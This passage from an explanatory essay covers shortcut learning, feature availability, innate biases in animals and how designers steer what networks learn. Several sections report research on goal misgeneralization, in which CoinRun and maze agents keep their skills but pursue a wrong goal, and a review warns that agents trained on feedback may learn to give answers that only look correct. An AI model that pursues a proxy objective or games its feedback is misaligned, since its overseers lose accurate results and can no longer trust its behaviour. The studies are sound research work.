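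The Next Web's report on the podcast presents the case against Sutton's objection. One study found that models deteriorate when synthetic data replaces human data, but another found no such collapse when developers add synthetic data to the human data. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words). Sutton's objection is weakest for mathematics and code. A program can check the answers in those fields, so computation can produce reliable new examples, as it can in games.

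Patel suggested a compromise: start with a language model, then have it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always has been, because people get locked into it.

Sutton is now trying to build the alternative. In 2025, according to The Decoder, he and David Silver, then DeepMind's head of reinforcement learning, wrote an essay calling for systems that improve by acting in the world and learning from the results. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed. Within five to ten years, they hope to build an agent with a trillion adjustable numbers that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, the same figure Brooks had cited in arguing against Sutton.

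Sutton also sounds more accepting of built-in knowledge in interviews than in the essay. "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge," Sutton said on the Sequoia podcast, as long as the agent goes on learning. Sutton had told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

### What would count against the lesson

The essay is hard to refute as written. Nielsen notes that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so a defender can always answer that a hand-designed system hasn't lost yet. A fairer test would fix a task, give both approaches increasing amounts of computation, and compare how quickly they improve. If the approach with more built-in knowledge kept improving faster over a very wide range of computation, that would count against the lesson. The molecular results come closest to such evidence, and larger experiments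 could show whether the trends eventually change.

Stockfish's developers are still adding hand-chosen inputs and still gaining strength from them, which doesn't fit the claim that the gains from built-in knowledge level off and that it then hinders progress. But the inputs may still help because Stockfish's network has to be small. If the lesson is right, they should become less useful as faster hardware allows larger networks, and the claim is wrong for chess if they keep helping just as much.

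Sutton's prediction about language models is the easiest to check. Oak Lab has set itself five to ten years. If agents that learn from experience still trail systems that start from human text after that time, Sutton's version of the lesson will have failed in a very important case. Patel's version, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, could survive because it is about finding the techniques that use computation most effectively. The argument about control doesn't depend on which approach does better, since language models and Oak Lab's planned agents would both learn their own features.

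## If designers do not choose the features, what does?

When people leave the features to training, how much a network relies on a feature depends partly on its predictivity, or how well it predicts the right answer. If most spam contains links and most ordinary mail doesn't, a filter should learn to rely on links. The network's reliance also depends on the feature's availability, or how easy it is to extract, and a feature can be easy to extract for reasons unrelated to the task. The background of a photograph, for example, often covers more pixels than the animal in front of it.

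### Separating predictivity from availability

Hermann and colleagues made artificial data to study the two separately. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for a "core" feature and one for a "shortcut" feature. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its number has the same sign as the label. In a typical setting, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut feature 0.85.

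The network does not receive the two numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core values, w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising α_s, which Hermann and colleagues call amplification, makes the shortcut more prominent but no more informative. They also tried nesting, in which a feature passes through several layers of a random network before it enters the input, so that the trained network has more steps to undo.

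Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible because it does carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier, which in this setting gives the core about two and a half times the shortcut's weight. Half of the 900 combinations they tested pair a shortcut value pointing to one label with a core value pointing to the other. Reliance runs from −1 for a classifier that always follows the core to 1 for one that always follows the shortcut, and

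shortcut bias = network's reliance − optimal classifier's reliance

One network they illustrate had a bias of 0.53, which means it followed the shortcut on roughly 120 more of the 450 conflicting combinations than the optimal classifier did.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, networks with more layers were more biased toward the shortcut. With equal predictivity and a ratio of 32, networks with a nonlinear function between layers, such as the one that replaces negative values with 0, were more biased than a network without one. Nesting had a similar effect, as networks relied more on the feature that took fewer steps to recover.

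The same thing happened with images. A standard vision network trained to classify pictures of a colored circle and a colored square relied more on the color of the larger shape, even when that color was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, but they relied more on the bird when the team enlarged it, removed patches of the background, or turned the background gray. Availability may also help explain why networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, while people go by shape.

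### Why a linear model recovers

Amplifying a feature matters early in training because it makes the feature's influence on the score grow faster. Suppose a linear model has two features that both equal 1 for a message labeled 1, and someone multiplies the first by 4. With both weights at 0, the score minus the label is −1, so the gradients are −4 and −1. A step size of 0.01 changes the weights to 0.04 and 0.01. The larger weight also multiplies a larger number, so the first feature now adds 0.16 to the score and the second adds 0.01. A feature's effective weight is its weight times its scale, so scaling a feature up four times makes its effective weight grow 16 times as fast. At the ratio of 64 in the experiments, the factor would be 64², or 4,096.

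This advantage need not last. Suppose that features and labels are all +1 or −1, that the shortcut matches the label in 85 percent of messages and the core in 90 percent, and that they make their mistakes independently. The shortcut is again scaled up four times. Averaging each update over all messages gives these effective weights:

| Steps | Shortcut | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
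| 100 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 800 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

When the two features disagree, the model follows the one with the larger effective weight, which is the shortcut for about the first 200 steps and the core after that. The shortcut's weight peaks around step 23, but the messages it gets wrong keep producing errors, which push the core's weight up. The shortcut's weight is then too high and comes down. The error of a linear model has a single lowest point, and rescaling a feature changes the route to that point but not the effective weights found there. If training stopped at step 100, though, the model would still follow the shortcut.

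A nonlinear network can instead fit each message the shortcut gets wrong separately, perhaps by responding to an odd combination of words that occurs only in that message. The training error then falls almost to zero, leaving little to push the network toward the core. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar point about images of digits in which color usually predicts the label. Color can't separate two training images that have the same color but different labels, so a network that relies on color has to fit such images using irrelevant details.

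Hermann and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of very wide two-layer networks, only nonlinear networks have an availability bias. A nonlinear network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ of 1.28 and 1.04, so the network would favor the less predictive shortcut if it were only about 1.24 times as amplified as the other feature. The proof shows which feature the network favors but not by how much, and it assumes tightly clustered data.

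### When shortcuts win, according to recent theory

Real data is often less tidy, and then even linear networks can favor shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained on data that falls into clusters, most of which share a shortcut. The network learns a feature faster if its cluster contains more examples, and also if the cluster's center is farther from zero, with the distance squared as in the calculation above. The effect of cluster size can outlast training. For clusters whose centers lie at right angles, the final weight of a feature is

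weight = πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its center from zero, and σ² is the spread within clusters. With m and σ² both equal to 1, a cluster with 45 percent of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5 percent gets 0.05. If σ² is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. A linear model does reach the best fit to its training data, then, but with widely scattered data the best fit mostly serves the common cases.

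LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed a harder rule, in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input alone predicts the label, but a third input matches it in most examples. They proved that a two-layer network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. The network ends up right on nearly all the examples where the third input matches the label and wrong on nearly all the others, even with enough data to have learned the rule without the shortcut. Once it answers the matching examples confidently, they produce very little error, so training does little to teach the network the real rule.

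The full proof applies only when exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network still eventually learns the rule but also keeps the shortcut.

Batch size, the number of examples averaged in each update, may also matter. In Li and colleagues' theory, training on all the data at once favors shortcuts, while training on small random batches favors core features. In their experiment with colored digits, the network learned color before the digits, and smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias. This need not conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result, because their network also trains on random batches but their proof needs very large ones. Li and colleagues' theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the core feature and the shortcut, but real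 networks may not divide them so neatly.

The amount of data also affects which features a network learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule plus the corrections it needs. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 85 percent of the time, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 90 percent of the time. Corrections take about 0.61 bits per example with the shortcut and 0.47 with the complex rule. The complex rule saves 0.14 bits per example, so it makes up for its extra 990 bits after about 7,000 examples. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as the best compressors did. More data is not always safer, because the complex feature is sometimes the unreliable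 one, and a smaller dataset keeps the network from learning it.

### Simple, early and common features take up more room

Availability also affects how a network represents features that it uses equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the number of 1s among four other entries was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

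The two features were equally important, since each determined one of the two answers. But a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, found that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variation in the network's activations and the hard one for only about 5 percent. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

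Part of the gap came from the order in which the network learned the features. When the team trained it on the hard question first, the gap narrowed, though the easy feature still took up more room. Another part arose because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, which can spread the feature over several patterns of activity. Frequency also affected how much room a feature took up. Of two equally difficult features, one present in half of the examples took up more room than one present in a tenth, although the network computed both perfectly.

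A researcher who judged a feature's importance by its share of the activations would therefore wrongly conclude that this network barely used the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by shifting the activations along the direction that represented each feature. They could flip every answer to the easy question without changing any answer to the hard one, and vice versa. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller shift. Shares can also mislead in comparisons between networks. According to the 2025 paper, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question.

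These patterns are not easy to predict from a network's design. When the team trained vision networks to identify the color, texture and shape of objects, plain convolutional networks represented color most strongly, as one would expect of the easiest feature. Residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they also learned color first and shape last. In another test, with three objects per image, both types favored color and texture over shape.

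### The agent that ran past the coin

More data of the same kind can't separate two features that always agree. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment from 2020 in which each image joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. Every network relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks and several standard training methods didn't change this.

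An agent can face the same ambiguity about what it should pursue. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. In the version used for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents receive a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning on many computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

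The researchers call this combination of intact abilities and a wrong goal "goal misgeneralization." The reward was correct, but it never distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of them, compared with 55.5 percent for a program that moved and jumped to the right at random. The trained agent's small advantage could easily come from avoiding obstacles. The paper promotes a proprietary remedy, and Armstrong and one of the four co-authors were at the company Aligned AI, but the result for the ordinary agent agrees with the original study.

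The agent's actual target is less clear. It might have been the wall behind the coin. To test this, the original team made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. During training, a second part of the system, called the critic, learns to estimate future reward, and its estimates help train the part that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no clear difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin.

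A maze experiment in the same paper is better evidence of a goal than CoinRun, where the agent could still be described as having a habit of moving right. The maze agent, drawn as a mouse, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still found its way to that corner through mazes it had not seen before, which takes more than a fixed habit. In another version, the team rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had generalized by color rather than shape, though nothing in the training reward favored either.

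### A few levels can make the difference

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. The maze agent, however, kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

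Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare examples may not be enough. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point, and an agent loses points by pursuing the wrong goal in only 1 percent of training levels. An agent that pursues that goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training is never exact, and if it only gets within 0.02 points of the best possible average, it could produce this agent. Their theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely, so it is consistent with the success with 2 percent of levels in CoinRun.

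Instead of drawing levels at random, they have a second program look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program will tend to pick levels where the cheese is away from the corner. In their experiments, this made agents more likely to learn the right goal, though not always. The method also requires designers to generate situations that reveal a wrong goal and to reward the right behavior in them, which is much easier in a maze than in most of the work people want agents to do.

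Language-model agents could develop a similar problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how such agents fail, notes that training on feedback may reward answers that look correct instead of ones that are. In a long task, even a small difference between the learned objective and the intended one can affect many actions before anyone notices. Developers can also score each step an agent takes, but the evidence that this helps comes mainly from mathematics, where steps are easy to check. It doesn't show that such scoring would reveal an agent pursuing the wrong objective throughout. The review describes a risk but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

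Designers strongly influence what a system treats as important, because they choose the data, the architecture and the order of training, but they often don't know what effect a choice will have. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that can generate as many different levels as needed, to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar ones. The game's designers also put every coin at the far right, which must have seemed harmless in a game about getting to the end. Moving a few coins is an easy correction, but someone first has to suspect that the coin's position matters.

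## Do animals learn what matters, or are they born with it?

Brains are the only known general learners that come to care about particular things. A child learns to recognize spoons, neighbors and money, and also comes to want some things and fear others. If all of this came from general learning, it would support Sutton's advice to build in only the methods an agent needs to make its own discoveries. The evidence suggests that some of it is learned and some is built in, and researchers disagree mostly about what the built-in part can contain.

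### Preferences that come before experience

Within minutes of birth, babies prefer to look at a simple face-like pattern, three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth, according to the review *Face detection mechanisms*. Researchers compare this with the same pattern upside down, which has the same brightness and the same amount of fine and coarse detail, so a baby attracted only by those properties should show no preference. In the classic head-turn experiments, researchers moved a pattern past newborns and measured how far the babies turned to follow it. *Face Orientation and Motion Differently Affect the Deployment of Visual Attention* lists studies that found the preference for upright faces with still and moving patterns, and with both drawings and realistic images.

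This need not mean that babies are born with a concept of a face, since they may prefer any pattern with more detail in its upper half. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* discusses work in which researchers swapped dark and light and found no significant preference for the upright pattern. Newborns may look for dark eyes on a lighter background, but the swap may also have made the pattern harder to pick out. Some researchers have reported that fetuses respond to face-like patterns in the last third of pregnancy, though *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes that others have questioned the methods used.

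The early preference for faces also doesn't last. Most studies find none between one and three months of age, but it returns after about three and a half months (*Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*). One explanation is that a crude inborn bias fades as a learned one takes over. Another is that babies between one and three months old vary so much that experiments miss the preference.

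Chicks provide cleaner evidence, because researchers can control everything they see after hatching. Chicks that have never seen a face prefer face-like patterns, and so do newly hatched tortoises. Chicks also imprint, meaning they soon learn what their mother looks like and follow her. They are attracted early on to hen-like shapes, especially the head and neck, so they will probably imprint on a hen. This attraction doesn't have to be specific to their own mother, because they can learn the details of her appearance. But a chick that sees no hen may imprint on a person or a moving box.

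Fear of snakes may develop in a similar way. A newer theory holds that people inherit a tendency to notice snake-like shapes, which gives them more chances to learn to fear snakes. An older theory held that they inherit the fear itself.

Behavior that looks inborn can still depend on experience. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought that chicks were born with a tendency to peck. In the 1950s his critic Daniel Lehrman cited research by Kuo that traced pecking to movements that begin inside the egg. Even basic perception varies with upbringing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. When Segall and colleagues tested people from 16 societies in the 1960s, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari saw equal lines as equal. Growing up among buildings with square corners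 may explain the difference.

### How one simple cue could teach a system to find hands

Hands are hard to learn about without labels because they are small, change shape constantly and rarely stand out in a picture. Yet infants learn to find them early, and then learn to tell where other people are looking. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman of the Weizmann Institute in Israel published a model in which a single cue, which they call a mover event, starts both processes (*From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*). A mover event occurs when a moving region of the image reaches a still region, which then moves or changes.

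The details are in Harari's doctoral thesis, *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2012). The program divides each video frame into squares of 30 by 30 pixels and follows the motion into and out of each one. Suppose a toy bear is on a table. A hand enters the bear's square, pauses and leaves with the bear. The square is still again but looks different, so the program marks whatever left it as a mover, without needing to recognize a hand or a bear.

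Harari tested the detector on 15 minutes of video in which people picked up objects and put them down 128 times. It caught 116 of these actions but also raised 124 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its detections were wrong. The program then tracked each mover for up to two seconds to collect more examples.

In a further test, Harari compared this method with other ways of proposing where hands might be. The table gives the percentage of proposals that were correct, using about 2,500 proposals from each method:

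| Cue | Correct proposals |
|---|---|
| Mover events and tracking | 64.7% |
| Points that change sharply in both space and time | 38.1% |
| Strongest motion | 16.8% |
| Patches typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Regions that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| General object detector | 0.2% |

The figure for motion comes partly from a second video, of people walking around without handling anything. The mover detector proposed no hands there.

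Next, the program trains two hand detectors, each of which provides training examples for the other. One uses the hand's appearance, and the other uses its position relative to the rest of the body. If an unfamiliar-looking hand appears at the end of an arm in a familiar pose, the second detector can find it and give the first a new example. The first can do the same for the second when a familiar-looking hand appears on an arm in an unfamiliar pose. After a few rounds, the system performed almost as well as one trained on the same videos with human labels.

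Mover events also supply labels for learning gaze direction, because people usually look at an object as they reach for it. At each event, the program saves an image of the person's face and the direction from the face to the object. It learned from these pairs to estimate where new people were looking, with accuracy close to that of adults under similar conditions. The program needed a ready-made face detector, which the researchers justify with evidence that infants can detect faces before they learn to follow gaze.

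The model shows that such a cue can be enough, but not that infants use it. Harari filmed with a fixed camera and tried to avoid shadows. He also tested whether a system could learn from views of its own hands instead, but it did worse and did not generalize to other people handling objects. Evidence from infants fits the general idea of learning from simple cues. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* found that infants' accuracy in following gaze differed between the horizontal and vertical directions, as a robot model had predicted. Theories in which infants first understand that someone is sharing attention with them don't predict this difference.

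Like SIFT and HOG, the mover detector is a hand-designed feature, with thresholds that the researchers chose. But SIFT and HOG limited what information a finished system could use, while the mover detector only selects training examples. The finished system can therefore also recognize a hand that waves in the air without moving anything else.

### Can genes attach a feeling to a learned idea?

A mover detector works on raw images. Death is an abstract idea that children have to learn, which makes an inborn fear of it harder to explain. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2022 that genes cannot produce such a fear directly:

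1. A direct mechanism would need a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death, and only then.
2. That circuit would have to connect to the neurons that represent death.
3. Which neurons those are depends on what the person has learned, so genes cannot specify the connection in advance.

Turner compared this to building an AI that values trees. Before training, nobody can say which of the network's activations will represent trees. Direct wiring is possible when the source of a signal is predictable. For example, genes could build a crude detector for cute faces because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are always in the same place.

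One objection is that a concept might end up in roughly the same place in most brains. Turner replied that brain areas develop very differently in people who are blind from birth. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, who still care about others. By August 2022 Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several such mental events at about 3 percent.

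Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied that evolution can shape the brain the same way it shapes the heart. Genetic variants change how a body develops, and natural selection keeps the variants that work, so this process doesn't require genes to respond to anything in the finished brain. Miller argued that adaptations such as the jumping spider's backward-facing eyes, which detect predators, already build in a fear of death in a practical sense.

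Miller also cited evidence from behavior genetics, which studies how far genetic differences explain differences between people. Its main measure is heritability:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

If scores on a political questionnaire have a variance of 100, and genetic differences account for 40 of it, the heritability is 0.4. Miller gave about that figure for political values. A review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49, and the family people grew up in usually made little difference. Heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 percent in infancy to 80 percent in adulthood. Miller thought the "shard theory" Turner developed with Quintin Pope implied the opposite, since it limited genes to setting up a few simple rewards early in life.

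Pope replied that he expected genes to explain about half the variation in values, and that the theory was about how genes do this. Heritability is weak evidence about the mechanism. Genes that make people tall probably make them more likely to enjoy basketball, so a love of basketball can be heritable although no gene encodes anything about the game. A trait can also depend heavily on genes and have low heritability. For example, genes direct the growth of fingers, but most differences in how many fingers people have come from accidents. Because twin studies usually compare people within one culture, they can also miss the effect of anything the whole culture shares.

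Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, explained why heritability might rise with age even if people learn their values. Suppose someone's inborn rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing. A sheltered child may never hear those ideas, but an adult has had many more chances to come across and adopt them.

Miller's evidence is strong against the idea that values come only from upbringing, but Turner, Pope and Byrnes don't hold that view. The comparison with the heart misses Turner's point, because the parts of a heart grow in predictable places whatever the animal learns. Miller is more convincing when he warns that people's failure to imagine a mechanism doesn't show that evolution never found one. Turner's argument makes a direct connection unlikely, but it doesn't rule out indirect ones.

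### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Byrnes has proposed an indirect connection. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90 percent of its volume and starts out producing nothing useful, much like an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by genes and supplies rewards and other training signals. The magazine Asterisk describes how the two could work together:

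1. The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit responds to a dark shape growing overhead, which could be a bird of prey, and makes the mouse run.
2. The learning subsystem meanwhile forms concepts from experience, in places that genes can't predict.
3. Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, receive input from many of these concepts. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal to flee. Connections that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken.
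4. Eventually a thought can activate a predictor by itself, and the steering subsystem can respond to the prediction.

Laughter is one of Byrnes's most developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal that a fight or chase is only play, like the bow dogs make before playing. In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem triggers laughter when there is some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety. Tickling causes mild alarm because it touches vulnerable parts of the body, such as the neck, while the company of a trusted person signals safety. Nothing is funny without some alarm, but too much alarm causes distress instead of laughter.

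The spam filter's learning rule can show how a predictor might extend this to learned situations. Suppose a predictor for laughter receives input from two concepts, "Dad's silly grin" and "kitchen," with both weights at 0 and a step size of 0.2. Dad grins and tickles the child in the kitchen, and the child laughs. The prediction was 0 and should have been 1, so both weights rise to 0.2. Later the child is in the kitchen alone and doesn't laugh. The prediction was 0.2 and should have been 0, so the kitchen's weight falls to 0.16. If the two situations keep alternating, the grin's weight approaches 1 and the kitchen's approaches 0. The grin can then set off laughter before any tickling starts, although no gene specified which neurons would represent the grin.

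Adults also laugh at jokes and awkward remarks. Byrnes suggests that a joke produces two thoughts in quick succession, one slightly alarming and one reassuring, and that their effects on the body overlap. This explanation is flexible enough to fit almost any joke, as he partly concedes. An earlier version of the rule also required other people to be present, but he dropped that condition because it seemed to imply that autistic people would never laugh.

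### Which parts have experimental support?

The best-supported claim is that old, deep parts of the brain contain specialized circuits for particular drives. Researchers have identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company, and others that help control mating. Rats whose cortex has been removed still play much like other rats.

Maps of the cells in the mouse brain also fit the division into learning and steering regions. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby regions contain the greatest variety of cell types, while the cortex and other learning regions mostly repeat the same few. We would expect this pattern if learning regions run a general method and steering regions contain many separate rules. But they credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems,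 so their interpretation is not independent support for his theory. The cell counts do provide independent support, although they don't show what the cells do.

There is less evidence for learned predictors. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send separate signals to different compartments of a learning center. A brain can therefore have more than one training signal. Young songbirds memorize an older bird's song and practice it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to the memorized song or further from it, so a learned memory helps determine the reward. When the bird sings to a mate, the error signals stop. Neither finding shows that people have the hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors that Byrnes suggests, or that these produce feelings such as shame and pride.

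The laughter circuit is also unconfirmed, so Asterisk's report that researchers have found it in tickled rats seems too strong. In *A Theory of Laughter* (last revised in December 2024), Byrnes says that a brain region associated with rat laughter is known, but that he could not identify the neurons that apply the rule. Destroying one part of the hypothalamus reduced rodent laughter more than tenfold, but Byrnes suspects that this part handles defensive reactions or that the operation damaged the real circuit nearby.

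### Does this support the bitter lesson?

The learning regions fit the bitter lesson well. Over about six million years, the human cortex has doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's, and according to Chen and Macosko it did so mostly by adding more copies of the same units. The steering regions contain a lot of specific content, so they fit less well with Sutton's advice to build in only methods of discovery. Byrnes guesses that describing a person's inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of code, but that describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

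Sutton could answer that evolution found this content through an enormous search, with no designer's insight. That is fair, and it makes brains better evidence that built-in priorities are useful than that people can write good ones. Ullman and colleagues wrote a useful cue, but they compared it with methods available in 2012. A large network trained on far more video might well learn to recognize hands without it. Even then, a cue or reward can give hands priority, which is different from learning to represent them.

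Designers can therefore use a fairly small set of built-in cues and rewards to direct what a system learns about and treats as important, without specifying the concepts it will learn. But the result still depends on the environment. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature, so as the climate has warmed, the migration has stopped matching the timing of plant growth. In people, a taste for calorie-rich food that once aided survival now contributes to obesity.

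Choosing the right cues is also much harder for some goals than for others. Byrnes notes that an AI with his laughter rule might laugh while it killed people, and that nobody knows how to write a built-in drive to do what a human supervisor wants. This second problem is also the basis of his objection to Silver and Sutton's plans for agents that learn from experience.

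## How much control over salience can designers keep?

Evolution uses built-in cues and rewards to direct what animals learn. AI designers can intervene in more ways, because they choose the training examples and can read and change a network's activations. Whether this makes up for no longer choosing the features depends partly on how much control designing features by hand gave them.

### What HOG's designers did not foresee

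HOG's designers decided how to compute every number in it but could not predict everything those numbers would match. The HOG-based deformable part model, for example, gave a picture of a lake a high score for "car." Vision researchers disagreed about whether to blame such errors on the features, the training data or the learning algorithm.

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, investigated by turning HOG descriptions back into pictures. No formula can do this exactly, because many pictures share the same description. Their program instead learned about 1,000 pairs of building blocks from about a million samples. Each pair consists of a small image patch (a column of U) and the matching piece of HOG description (a column of V). For a new description y, the program finds a small set of weights α that rebuilds it, then applies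 the same weights to the image patches:

y ≈ Vα, picture = Uα

The picture rebuilt from the lake looked like a car. Other errors had seemed absurd in the photographs, such as a chair detector responding to a bus or a person detector responding to cherries. In the rebuilt pictures, the bus looked like a real chair and the cherries looked like a real person.

These pictures contain some guesswork. The program could even color grass and sky correctly, presumably because it had learned what usually goes with such descriptions. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Vondrick and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each of about 5,000 image windows per category that the part model had picked out, using the rebuilt pictures. They did about as well as the part model on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. They were almost perfect when they saw the original photographs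 of the chair windows. Some of their errors may have come from imperfect rebuilding, but HOG had probably discarded much of the information they needed, in which case more training data would not have fixed the detector.

HOG's correction for lighting worked as its designers wanted, but it also had the unplanned effect of bringing out clutter hidden in the dark. When a photograph of a man in a dark room is rebuilt from its HOG features, the new picture shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair that a person can't see in the original.

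People who designed features by hand had full control over the formula but much less control over what it would respond to. Designers of HOG-based detectors also did not directly choose how much each feature mattered, because training set the weights.

### Changing the data

The most common way to influence a learned feature is to change the training data. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this with networks that recognized objects more by surface texture than by shape.

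To measure the problem, they made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all four networks in the test had classified correctly on their own. People and networks chose among 16 categories, and Geirhos and colleagues counted the answers that matched either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

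If a network answered "cat" for 20 such images, "elephant" for 60 and something else for 20, its shape bias would be 20/80, or 25 percent. People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet and 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used later network.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the outline of a cat but replaced the texture of its fur with unrelated brushstrokes. The same ResNet-50 design, trained on the repainted images, had a shape bias of 81 percent.

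Repainting the training images made texture useless for predicting the label, so the network learned to use shape without being told to. It handled noise and changes in contrast better than the usual network, although it had never trained on them, but it handled blurred images worse. On ordinary photographs, the right label was among its top five guesses 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for the usual network. A network trained on both repainted and ordinary images, then trained further on ordinary ones, reached 93.3 percent.

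This is effective control, but it is indirect. It also depends on someone discovering the problem first, as with the coin in CoinRun.

### Making a feature impossible to use

Architecture can give a firmer guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues also tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that classify images using only small patches. The smallest patches are 9 by 9 pixels, so the network cannot relate a cat's ears to its tail, or use overall shape at all, whatever its training data.

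Using only local detail, this BagNet still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted images, the figure was 10 percent, compared with 79 percent for the full ResNet-50.

A BagNet's designers directly control only what the network can't use. The full ResNet-50 can use shape, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will. Excluding a feature can also fail if another feature stands in for it, as high school did for race in the grade predictor example.

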